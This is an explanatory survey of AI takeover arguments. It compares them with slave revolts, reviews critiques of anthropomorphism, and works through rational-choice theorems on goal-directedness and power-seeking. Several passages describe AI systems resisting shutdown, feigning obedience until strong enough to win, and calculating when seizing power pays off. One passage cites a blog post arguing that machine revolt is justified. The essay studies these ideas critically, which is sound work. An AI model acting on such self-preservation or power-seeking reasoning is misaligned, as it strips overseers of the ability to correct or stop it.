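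Some writers think a real machine revolt could be justified. *AI Apocalypse Robot Rebellion* (2024), a philosopher's blog post, describes what it calls a paradox in building machines as capable as people. Such machines would seem to deserve a person's moral status, but companies want them largely because they could own them and work them without pay or time off. If AI workers got wages and holidays, companies would have less reason to build them. The post concludes that it would make sense for such machines to revolt if they could, for the same reasons people have.

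That conclusion conflates what a machine deserves with what it would want. Human slaves had both a right to freedom and a strong desire for it, so nobody had to separate the two. An AI system might deserve better treatment without wanting it, or seek power without having any moral claim.

Uprising is only one of the fears that AI stories express. Stephen Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and arranged what they found into four pairs:

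| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owner power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

In their account, control links each hope to its fear. For example, an owner who arms a servant to dominate other people has the most to lose if the servant stops obeying. Of the four fears, only uprising clearly needs a machine with aims of its own. People could lose their work, identity or interest in one another through machines that have no goals. Cave and Dihal argue that these hopes and fears can affect how people develop and regulate the technology, even when they have little basis in its actual capabilities.

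### What the technical argument keeps

The slave revolt model of AI takeover assumes a single opponent, a history of subjection, resentment, a wish for freedom and a sudden break with the old order. The technical argument requires only a capable system pursuing a goal that leaves out human welfare.

The physicist Stephen Hawking described a danger from AI that involves no resentment. He compared it to a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill, even though the engineer in charge doesn't hate ants.

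Enslaved people wanted freedom for its own sake as well as for what they could do with it, whereas the grid manager resists replacement because it would lose control of the networks. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, generalises this reasoning. A master could end a revolt by freeing the slaves, but freedom would not satisfy a system that wants the world's resources for something else.

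Earlier subjection also becomes unimportant. The system has a reason to act against people because they can interfere with its plans, and kind owners can do that as easily as cruel ones. If the technical argument is right, treating an AI system well might be the decent thing to do, but it would not by itself make the system safe.

An AI takeover scenario doesn't have to involve a single, united opponent. In a real revolt, many people have to find and trust one another, whereas fiction often treats all machines as one side from the start. Technical writers often imagine one system, or many copies of it with the same goal. AI systems with different goals might or might not cooperate against people, and they may have no shared dislike of humans to unite them.

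Many versions keep the sudden break for a strategic reason. If a system would lose an open conflict today, it does better by appearing obedient until it can win. This produces a hidden adversary, a turning point and a contest for control. A slaveholder who feared a conspiracy would recognise all three, but they follow from two parties having incompatible aims while one is temporarily weaker, and don't depend on human psychology. A goal-directed system could also gain power slowly and openly, and in other scenarios people lose control gradually with no adversary. The forecaster in the first section isn't hiding or contesting anything, so comparing that disaster to a revolt doesn't help explain it.

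### The charge of anthropomorphism

Critics often say that the fear of AI takeover is anthropomorphism, the mistake of attributing human characteristics to things that lack them. The blog post *Lemoine Syndrome* argues that people who worry AI will "want" to avoid being unplugged are projecting their own evolved selfishness onto software that follows its users' orders. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues that natural selection gave humans their drive for dominance and that a designed intelligence need not share it. The philosopher Niels Wilde attributes the fear to AI's apparent intelligence and lack of transparency, which remind people more of humans than of machines.

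Gulf News' *The real reason we're afraid of robots* suggests that the projection may begin with the assumption that matter cannot think. When a machine seems to think, people keep that assumption and credit the machine with an immaterial mind. The mixture of matter and mind frightens them, and they mistake their fear for a threat from the machine, so the faithful servant starts to look like a rebel. This might explain why the story has lasted, but it isn't evidence about whether the danger is real, since people can fear something dangerous for poor reasons.

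Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction, but they reject the claim that future AIs will take revenge for unpaid work. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry behind human vengefulness or fairness. They compare the mistake to old magazine covers on which insect-like aliens carry off beautiful women. The illustrators imagined themselves in the alien's place and didn't consider that it might not find the woman attractive.

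They also reject the opposite stereotype, which they call "mechanomorphism". This is the expectation that an AI will behave like a mindless machine, such as a runaway lawnmower that destroys humanity without knowing that anyone would object. They argue that a system good enough at prediction to be that dangerous would know exactly what its operators meant, but they worry that it wouldn't care. They expect training to produce an AI with strange goals of its own, which kills people as a side effect of pursuing those goals or as a step towards them.

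Their main example is chess. In 1989 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, said no machine would ever beat him, because a program could not have intuition or imagination. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in a way he called wonderful and extremely human, and the following year it beat him in a match. Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions for moves that led to a win, without any love of chess or cunning. A human would have needed inspiration to find some of those moves.

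Deep Blue is a counterexample to critics' claim that a machine would need feelings to pursue an aim competently, but it doesn't show that advanced AI will have the kind of aim that leads to takeover. Deep Blue behaved as though it wanted to win, but only within a game of chess, and it had no reason to stop IBM from switching it off afterwards. Someone can therefore accept Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about emotions and still doubt that training will produce a system with wide-ranging, long-term goals.

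### Do researchers rely on the image?

The charge of anthropomorphism would be more serious if the research literature depended on human comparisons. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that anthropomorphic and speculative ideas of AI prevail in them. They found 233 entries in Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024, and reached the 81 by removing duplicates and screening the rest in two rounds. At least two of the three reviewers read each of these papers.

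Some of the examples Bareis and colleagues give closely fit the image of a slave revolt. One paper stipulates that AI will develop motivations once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Another divides the future into periods before and after machines become self-conscious. Bareis and colleagues object that such papers tend to assume machine consciousness without explaining how it would arise. They also describe a recurring story of sudden loss of control, which they think creates a sense that humanity has only a short time to act.

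But the review's idea of anthropomorphism is broad enough to include measuring AI against human performance, as chess matches and benchmarks do, and defining dangerous AI by its ability to beat people at planning, persuasion or hacking. Carlsmith defines advanced capability in much the same way. These comparisons don't attribute human motives to a system, any more than saying that a crane can lift more than a person attributes human motives to the crane. The review refers to "many" papers or "a considerable proportion" of them without counting, so it's unclear how many attribute emotions or consciousness to machines and how many only compare abilities.

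The search may have favoured this result. The reviewers searched for "rogue AI" and variants of "uncontrollable AI", as well as broad terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". An author who writes "rogue AI" already describes the system as something that has broken away from its controllers. The broad terms could also find papers on accidents or weapons, but the reviewers' questions were specifically about AI out of control. The reviewers give totals for each database but not for each search term, so the size of this bias is unclear.

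The database search also predates the 2025 and 2026 experiments with AI agents, and it left out the reports and online essays that contain much of the technical argument, including Carlsmith's and Grace's. Bareis and colleagues chose peer-reviewed work because they expected its arguments to be more rigorous, and they acknowledge that this leaves out some views in the field. Their review is good evidence that part of the academic literature uses careless language about machine minds. It is weaker evidence for their further conclusion that the risks are implausible, because a badly written argument for a danger doesn't make the danger less likely.

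In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied spoken arguments about AI risk. They used several language models to extract each conclusion and its supporting premises from statements by guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* between April 2018 and March 2026. The models then compared optimists with pessimists to find where their reasoning first diverged. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

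On existential risk, 106 conclusions were pessimistic and 87 were optimistic. About 40 per cent of the basic disagreements were about what causes what and another 26 per cent were about forecasts, both well above the shares expected from the mix of premises. Only 11 per cent were about values. These guests are a small and unusual group, but they were mostly not arguing about whether machines deserve freedom or whether human extinction would be bad.

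The most common pessimistic mechanism, in 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers, was a misaligned superintelligence pursuing goals that have no place for humans. This is the indifference argument, which doesn't involve a revolt. One of the optimists' replies, in six chains, was that AI lacks the drives that would motivate such harm because people design it and evolution does not. If "drives" means ambition or resentment, this reply answers the slave revolt argument but not the indifference argument. If it means any lasting goal, the reply addresses the indifference argument too, but optimists then have to show that designers can control which goals a system acquires in training.

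Koçak and colleagues describe the underlying dispute as design versus emergence, or whether AI is an artefact that its makers can anticipate and control or a process that exceeds their foresight. The slave revolt illustrates this dispute poorly, because slaveholders knew what the people they enslaved wanted, while pessimists about AI worry that nobody knows what goals an AI system will have.

### What the image hides

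Several critics object less to the emotions the story gives the machine than to the people it leaves out. *The relevance of culture in the age of AI*, an essay from the Berlin research institute HIIG, draws on the French critic Roland Barthes, who argued that myths remove politics from the things they describe. The essay argues that when people treat AI as a mythical creature, they forget who made it and why, and stop noticing the power relations it extends. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, goes further and calls the fear of superintelligence a psychological displacement. In Heffernan's view, autonomous machines stand in for the AI industry's responsibility for environmental and social damage, which the industry cannot acknowledge.

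*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) attributes the field's bold predictions partly to vague theory and partly to the temptation to exploit the economic and political turmoil around AI. Singler notices a smaller effect of the servant image, which is that people are so used to technological servants that they sometimes assume work is automated when a human is doing it.

A revolt also has a recognisable beginning, which makes it a bad model for slow harm. Someone watching for one might see nothing wrong while companies and governments hand over one decision after another to AI. In the forecaster story, the important event is the decision to lay off the engineers who used to check the forecaster's numbers, and it happens without any rebellion.

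This criticism applies to goal-directed scenarios too. Before the grid manager could seize the electricity networks, somebody had to connect it to most of the world's power stations and leave it running them. Bareis and colleagues found that almost none of the 81 papers they reviewed discussed such background conditions, including who owns the infrastructure. One exception, by Leggett, compares out-of-control AI to a corporate market that already manipulates people to earn a return on capital. This doesn't refute the technical argument, since a system with dangerous goals would be dangerous whoever built it. But analysts who begin the story when the machine turns on its owners leave out the period when people could most easily have prevented the disaster.

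### The kind master

Everything Is Horrible's *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution* praises Benjanun Sriduangkaew's novel *Machine's Last Testament* (2020) for connecting its sentient machines with systems of oppression instead of with the oppressed. Sparrow's philosophical paper *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) similarly reverses the roles, arguing that humans would become the slaves even if the AI treated them well.

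Sparrow begins with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers in control might "keep us as pets". Many researchers respond by trying to make sure that a superintelligence would be friendly. Sparrow thinks this misses the problem and turns to the republican theory of freedom developed by the philosopher Philip Pettit. On that theory, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to respect the other's interests. This is true even if it never interferes. A dog with a kind owner may be free to go anywhere in the house, but only as long as the owner allows it.

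Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator, even if it interfered only for people's benefit and perhaps asked them first what they wanted. Citizens of a free state can contest the government's decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it, but the literature on superintelligence usually assumes that humans could not overthrow a superintelligent AI. Even a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone would not be enough for Sparrow, because people would still depend on what it wanted. Only a machine that *could not* act against human interests would leave them free, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

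The argument assumes that people would have no reliable way to overrule or switch off the system. If they kept one, the system would not dominate them, however intelligent it was. But people who willingly handed control to a kind machine and could not take it back would be no freer than people whose machines had seized it, so whether the machines revolted is irrelevant to whether people are dominated.

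Domination in Pettit's sense also requires an agent whose will the weaker party depends on. The grid manager could be a master, cruel or kind, but the forecasting program could not, because it has no will to impose. The companies that own such a program could still use it to dominate everyone who relies on their electricity.

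## Do theorems about rational choice show that advanced AI will pursue goals and seek power?

The argument about an indifferent machine requires that a capable AI system end up with lasting goals and that those goals give it a reason to take power. Some researchers have tried to derive both claims from the mathematics of rational choice, without assuming anything about who built the system or what it wants. Proving one claim would not prove the other, but if both proofs worked, more capable machines would normally resemble the grid manager rather than the forecaster.

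### From capability to goals

Both steps rely on expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent takes that action. Suppose an agent rates a dry picnic at 10, an afternoon indoors at 6 and a wet picnic at 0. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, the picnic has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the agent goes. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected utility falls to 5 and the agent stays at home.

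In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility whenever its preferences meet four conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two options, and its preferences must not run in a circle. A tiny change in a gamble's odds must not reverse a clear preference, and mixing the same extra possibility into two gambles must not change which one the agent prefers. Preferences that meet all four conditions have choice coherence.

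The coherence argument holds that capable AI systems will end up with coherent preferences, because an agent with incoherent preferences will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Training, competition or the system's own attempts to improve itself should gradually remove habits that cause needless losses, so a highly optimised system should look like an expected utility maximiser. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, attributes a version of this reasoning to Eliezer Yudkowsky and is sceptical of it.

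A series of trades like this is called a money pump, and one of Grace's examples of circular preferences can be turned into one. An agent likes apples better than bananas, bananas and oranges equally, oranges better than pears, and pears better than apples. Suppose it will pay $1 to swap a fruit for one it likes better, and will swap for free between fruits it likes equally. It starts with an apple and $100. It pays $1 to swap the apple for a pear, and another $1 to swap the pear for an orange. It then swaps the orange for a banana for free, and pays $1 to swap the banana for an apple. The agent now has an apple again but only $97, and after 33 rounds of these trades it has an apple and $1.

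The money pump only works on an agent that accepts each offer without looking ahead. An agent that foresaw the cycle of trades could refuse the first one and keep its money without changing its preferences.

Some incoherent preferences are even easier to protect from exploitation. Someone might have no preference between a career as a lawyer and one as a violinist, even if the lawyer's salary rose by $500. If they liked the two careers equally, the raise would make them prefer law. A trader could offer to swap the better-paid legal job for the violin, and then the violin for the legal job at its original salary, leaving them $500 worse off. But a person can avoid that loss by never accepting something worse than what they have already given up. Following this rule requires no sacrifice, and someone who follows it still has preferences that no single utility function describes. Tarsney refers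 readers to Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales for detailed criticism of the coherence argument.

Grace also doubts that a system trying to repair its own preferences would necessarily succeed. The fruit trader's customer might notice that it treats oranges inconsistently and decide to value them the same as pears. Its preferences would still be circular, because it would still prefer pears to apples and apples to bananas. The trader would make $2 each time around instead of $3. Grace guesses that failed repairs like this are rarer than successful ones, but doesn't claim to know.

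### Any behaviour maximises something

The customer in the money pump looks foolish only if we assume it cares about fruit and money. If it enjoys trading, paying $3 for each cycle of trades might be reasonable.

More generally, any possible pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function. For any system, one such function assigns 1 to every possible history in which the system does exactly what it actually does, and 0 to every other history. Even a rock lying still maximises a function of this kind. An engineer who knows only that a system maximises *some* utility function therefore can't predict what it will do next, including whether it will resist shutdown.

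In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow proves a very similar result for single decisions. If a full description of each outcome includes the agent's own choice, then for any act, there are infinitely many sets of desires that would make it the best one. To prove this, he assigns one value to every outcome in which the agent performs the act and a lower value to all the others. If those values are 10 and 3, the act has an expected utility of 10 and every alternative has 3, regardless of what else happens.

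The theorem yields predictions only once someone restricts what the utility function can depend on. If it can depend only on the fruit and money an agent has at the end of the day, a maximiser will not go round the circle. But that prediction depends mostly on the restriction, which doesn't come from the theorem. An AI system might care about the future state of the world, its own conduct, or nothing, and researchers would have to study the system to find out.

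A defender of the coherence argument can reply that the restriction is often realistic. Developers train AI agents to get results, such as code that passes its tests, and a system that kept undoing its own work would score badly. This is a good reason to expect agents to be somewhat consistent in pursuing the results that training rewards. It is less clear that this consistency would extend to results far outside the task or years after it ends. Either way, the reply depends on how training works, so it needs evidence about training.

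### Tending towards an outcome without always pursuing it

A system can make an outcome much more likely and still ignore excellent opportunities to promote it, as Grace's tidying machine does. A far more sophisticated system could do the same.

In one of Grace's imagined futures, an AI system works to make Walmart as profitable as possible. It forecasts demand, makes strategic plans and thinks about the company's comparative advantages. It doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, even if that would raise profits, because its designers made it behave like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, and such a person wouldn't do that.

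Grace accepts that coherence arguments may identify a real pressure on such a system to become more like a maximiser. But the pressure is finite, and how fast it would change a particular system is an empirical question. So is how much goal-directedness it takes to cause a disaster. If the pressure would take a thousand years to make the Walmart system dangerous, it gives little reason to worry about that system.

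One reply is that if many slightly different Walmart systems compete, the more relentless ones may earn more, and companies may keep and copy those. Another is that a world full of mild systems would still be in danger if somebody built one relentless system that could overpower them. Both replies are plausible, but they rest on economic pressure and the balance of power between AI systems, not on theorems about choice.

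Carlsmith's 2025 essay suggests a third reply. It argues that to be dangerous, a system needs only enough coherence to carry out its chosen plan without abandoning it for other priorities. People manage this when they build a house, although few of them would meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. So a system could take over while being far from a perfect maximiser, and even an almost perfectly coherent system might have no interest in doing so.

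### From goals to power

The second step begins with a system that already has goals. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would develop the same basic drives. Bostrom (2012) developed this into a two-part argument. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones.

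The usual list of intermediate goals includes survival, resources, better technology, greater intelligence and keeping one's present goals. Stuart Russell illustrates survival with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. A system whose goal is more paperclips has a reason to keep that goal, since it would expect fewer paperclips if someone changed it. Gallow quotes an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi still has a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove people who might interfere.

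Later writers grouped most of these goals under the heading of power. Tarsney explains that this is natural because staying alive, gaining resources and learning more all make an agent better able to get what it wants.

The thesis is vague because Bostrom defines it in terms of things that raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, without specifying what that chance is compared with. Stealing a car raises a traveller's chance of arriving on time compared with staying at home, but perhaps not compared with catching the train. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

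### One end state against three

A small example shows how a mathematical version works. The operators are about to switch off the grid manager. If it lets them, the only end state is shutdown. If it stops them, it can choose among three: running the grid as cheaply, as reliably or as cleanly as possible. An observer knows nothing about its goals except that it prefers some of these four states to others.

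We can represent this ignorance by assigning the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the four states in a random order. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, the state worth 4 is one the manager can reach only by staying on, so the probability that it does best by resisting shutdown is 18/24, or 3/4. With 99 ways to run the grid instead of three, the probability would be 99 per cent.

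Alexander Turner and four colleagues proved a much more general result in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains and criticises it. Their model has a finite number of states, and an agent moves between them and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the state now, and *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward an agent would collect by starting there and acting as well as possible. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

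If the manager stays in its end state forever, the formula reduces to the average value of the best end state it can reach. When the manager can choose among the three ways of running the grid, the best one is worth 4 in three quarters of cases and 3 in the rest, so the power at that point is 3.75. Shutdown offers no further choice, so its power is 2.5, the average of the four values.

Turner and colleagues' first theorem compares two states where the futures available from one include a copy of the futures available from the other, possibly with different labels. It shows that the state with more options has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. Here, "most" means that at least as many reshufflings of the rewards favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. A second theorem shows that, in the same sense and under some further conditions, moving towards the larger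 set tends to be the best choice. Models like this usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so agents in them tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but didn't prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The result depends on the agent being able to choose again later. Suppose the manager could stay on but would then run the grid in one of the three ways at random. It would have to compare shutdown with the average value of the other three states. Shutdown is better than that average if it is worth 4 or 3, and worse if it is worth 2 or 1. The probability of resisting falls from 3/4 to 1/2, although there are still three ways to stay on and only one way to shut down.

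### Useful things that an agent will not pursue

Gallow's main objection is that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power, resources and so on would be useful to an agent if it had them with the claim that the agent will probably pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many of his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take time that he values more than the money, and he might fail.

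In his clearest case, an AI system's only goal is to bring a customer a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. The system could first make itself more intelligent, develop advanced technology and hoard resources, but that would be irrational because the customer would wait longer for the milk.

Some people reply that gaining power would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who makes this reply is assuming something about what the system wants. This is a problem for people who started from the claim that its desires could be anything. They could still use evidence about real systems to argue that the drawbacks would be minor, but their argument would no longer rest on rationality alone.

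Gallow also calculates what an agent with random desires would do. He assumes that every possible world has the same expected value to the agent, that values above and below this are equally likely, and that the value of one world gives no information about the value of another. If the agent makes only one decision, any act is then as likely to be better than a given alternative as to be worse. This is why the manager's chance of resisting fell to 1/2 when it could not choose what happened next.

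Biases appear when there are three or more acts. If the random values follow a bell curve, the agent is more likely to choose an act with a predictable result. The expected utility of a less predictable act averages over many possible worlds, so that act is less likely to be the best or the worst option. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent chooses the three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. The bias towards predictable results doesn't obviously favour seeking power, since an agent that made itself more intelligent might be less sure of what it would do afterwards.

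Agents with random desires are also biased towards choices that leave them more choices later, which agrees with Turner and colleagues' result. For example, a game might offer four different prizes, one each day, and end when the player takes one. An agent with random desires will take the first prize only if it prefers that prize to the other three, so it waits with probability 3/4.

But an agent that favours options leading to more choices later does not necessarily favour survival. In another of Gallow's games, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because most of its possible plans begin with playing. Such an agent also would not necessarily want a world without people, since dealing with other agents gives it many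 more decisions to make.

Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, disputes that goal preservation belongs on Bostrom's list. It argues that an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to its goals, because it no longer has that goal once it drops it.

Gallow warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to choose either. The warning is a fair criticism of the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. It is less reassuring to a risk analyst, who may want to prevent even a disaster with a 5 per cent chance.

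### Can anyone rank positions by power?

Tarsney thinks there is some truth in instrumental convergence and tries to state it more precisely. In his framework, an agent's power is the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. He assumes an expected utility maximiser with randomly generated goals. The random process favours no outcome in advance and rules out no utility function, but the agent almost certainly cares about something.

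Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose a new position than its old one if the new position lets it do everything it could do before and more. If the new position expands the agent's options in every direction, as a large supply of money or computing power might, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. Survival usually keeps all the options an agent would have if dead and adds more, because a living agent can normally get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

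Real decisions rarely work this way, because most involve giving something up. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will prefer. With four possible outcomes, his proof compares two positions. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the other three with 1/6 each.

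An easily pleased agent values three of the four outcomes at 1 and the other at 0. It prefers the position where it can rule out the bad outcome, because its expected utility there is 1, compared with 5/6 in the other position. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It prefers the position where it can raise the chance of that outcome, because its expected utility there is 1/2, compared with 1/3. We can't tell which position a random agent would probably choose without knowing how common each kind of agent is.

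Absolute power is an exception. Whatever its goals, an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could do at least as well as it could in any other position. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of an AI system that has a good chance of controlling almost everything. It may be much less useful for predicting the behavior of one that operates among many powerful people and machines, where trying to gain power is risky and means giving up other things.

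Even then, one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would happily accept whatever toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. An AI takeover requires disempowering others, and Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power would also have reason to do that.

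### How strong the thesis would need to be

Thorstad argues that even if agents will pursue power, it doesn't follow that they will cause a catastrophe. Most people pursue some power, if only by working for a salary, but few would rob a bank and almost nobody tries to rule the world. The argument needs a stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It says that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in a way that amounts to an existential catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country can seek power without obliterating its rivals, perhaps because it cares at least a little about their people.

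One could support the stronger claim by arguing that developers will probably build misaligned systems. Thorstad agrees that some misalignment is likely, but misalignment can be minor, as in a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to another goal that it outweighed that harm. He argues that existing examples of misspecified or misgeneralised goals are nowhere near this extreme, and that many involve very simple systems.

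He also told GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence against the idea that an advanced system would be too literal-minded to understand an instruction. It isn't evidence against the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a dangerous system to understand what people want and not care.

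Thorstad makes three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. One is that the theorems address the wrong part of the argument. A tendency to avoid shutdown helps explain why people could not stop a system that already has goals that would disempower humanity, but it doesn't explain why the system would have those goals.

Another objection is that the result depends on how the model represents shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In the grid example, Dreamland could contain nine states, in each of which the disconnected manager counts sheep in a different way. There would then be 12 end states, and the probability that the manager's favourite is in Dreamland would be 9/12. The same reasoning that predicted the manager would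 resist shutdown would now predict that it enters Dreamland.

If the prediction is right, developers could solve the problem by adding ways of counting sheep. If it is wrong, that is presumably because no sensible agent would care much which of the nine ways it used. But then counting states is not a reliable way to predict whether an agent would accept shutdown. The same objection applies to the three ways of running the grid, because the probability of 3/4 depends on treating them as separate states that the manager might value very differently.

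The last objection, from Thorstad, is that even if most ways of reshuffling an agent's values would make it avoid shutdown, it doesn't follow that the agent could easily have had such values. For example, he would much rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do would create many more reshufflings that favour crime, but it wouldn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. His upbringing didn't assign values to these acts at random, and training doesn't assign an AI system's goals at random either.

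This is probably the most serious problem with applying the theorems to real systems, since Turner and colleagues' original model includes no training. But the theorems could still be relevant, because training may settle some of a system's goals and leave others to chance, as it did for the agent that went to the coin's old location. Treating the goals left to chance as randomly drawn might be reasonable. Someone would still have to show how much training leaves unsettled and whether that affects power-seeking.

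### When taking power is worth it

Carlsmith now says that some of his earlier work was too vague about instrumental convergence. His 2025 essay lists conditions that must hold before a system seeks power in the way that worries people. The system must plan, have long-term goals, think of seizing power as an option, and be coherent enough to follow through. Seizing power must also be better than the system's best alternative, all things considered.

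A simplified calculation shows how the last condition works. Let *S* be the value the system puts on its best well-behaved option, *A* the value of the power it would gain, and *I* how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed. Let *F* be the value of a failed attempt and *p* the chance of success. Seizing power is rational if:

*p*(*A* − *I*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

If *A* is 100, *I* is 10, *F* is 0 and *S* is 60, the system should try only if its chance of success is above 2/3. If people gave it a better alternative, worth 81, it would need a chance above 90 per cent. If it strongly disliked lying and violence, so that *I* rose to 50, it wouldn't try even if success were certain. Power would be useful to the system in all these cases.

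Carlsmith observes that the classic argument avoids most of this arithmetic by assuming a superintelligence that can take over easily in many different ways. Its chance of success is then close to 1, so the possibility of failure hardly affects its choice. It can also look for a method it doesn't mind using, which brings *I* close to zero. The choice then depends on whether *A* is greater than *S*, and even a slight preference for having power would be enough. Tarsney's result about absolute power suggests a similar conclusion.

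It is uncertain whether an AI system will ever be in that position. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" if AI capabilities improve extremely fast. But he thinks slightly weaker AI systems would already exist by then, and people could use them to protect computer networks and monitor the new system. This would make it harder for one system to take over, but people would then depend on the weaker systems not to seek power themselves, together or separately.

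### What the theorems leave open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function can describe any preferences that meet certain conditions. Money pumps show that an agent whose preferences break those conditions in some ways can lose money if it trades without looking ahead. Neither result shows that a capable system will have preferences about the world at all.

The results about power show that an expected utility maximiser with randomly drawn goals will tend to favour positions that keep more options open, at least when it gives up nothing else to reach them. They also show that such an agent would find absolute power at least as good as any other position. No theorem shows that training produces agents with anything like random goals, or that a typical agent would give up a lot for power.

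To predict whether the grid manager will fight its operators, an engineer would therefore need to know whether the actual system's goals concern the grid's future over the coming years or only finishing today's work, and how much weight its plans give to people's lives. The engineer would also need to know whether it could defeat the operators and how well it would fare, by its own standards, if it did what they asked.

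## Can advanced AI be useful without goals, and would it stay that way?

If the grid manager had no goals, its operators would not need to know whether it valued their lives above its plans. Several researchers have proposed building advanced AI without goals. It would supply knowledge or advice, and people would decide what to do with it. Critics doubt that such AI could compete with goal-directed agents or that it would remain without goals for long.

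### Tools that only advise

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute hoped to design a superintelligent agent with goals friendly to humanity. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from such an agent above 90 per cent, even if 100 highly qualified people had checked the case for its safety. He thought the institute had neglected a safer option, which he called tool AI.

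Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. The program has no reason to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to get the driver anywhere. Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as a change to one instruction. An agent calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then carries it out, while a tool does the same calculation and then explains the result to a person. Since most software keeps calculation and execution separate, he argued, programmers could write a very intelligent program and leave out the execution. He thought people could then use it to work out how to build a safe agent, if they still wanted one.

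Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He pointed out that much software acts without asking anyone. Computers reallocate their own memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs buy shares within microseconds. People overlook these programs because they see only the ones that make suggestions.

Yudkowsky's more serious objection was about how a tool would explain its recommendations. Deep Blue could recommend moving a pawn, but its full reason would be a tree of billions of positions. If a future tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might have no way to check the claim. Designers would want the tool to give explanations that people understand, so it would have to choose among possible explanations by predicting how a reader would react to each. That would make it an agent by the definition used here,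 since it would be selecting outputs for their effect on the reader.

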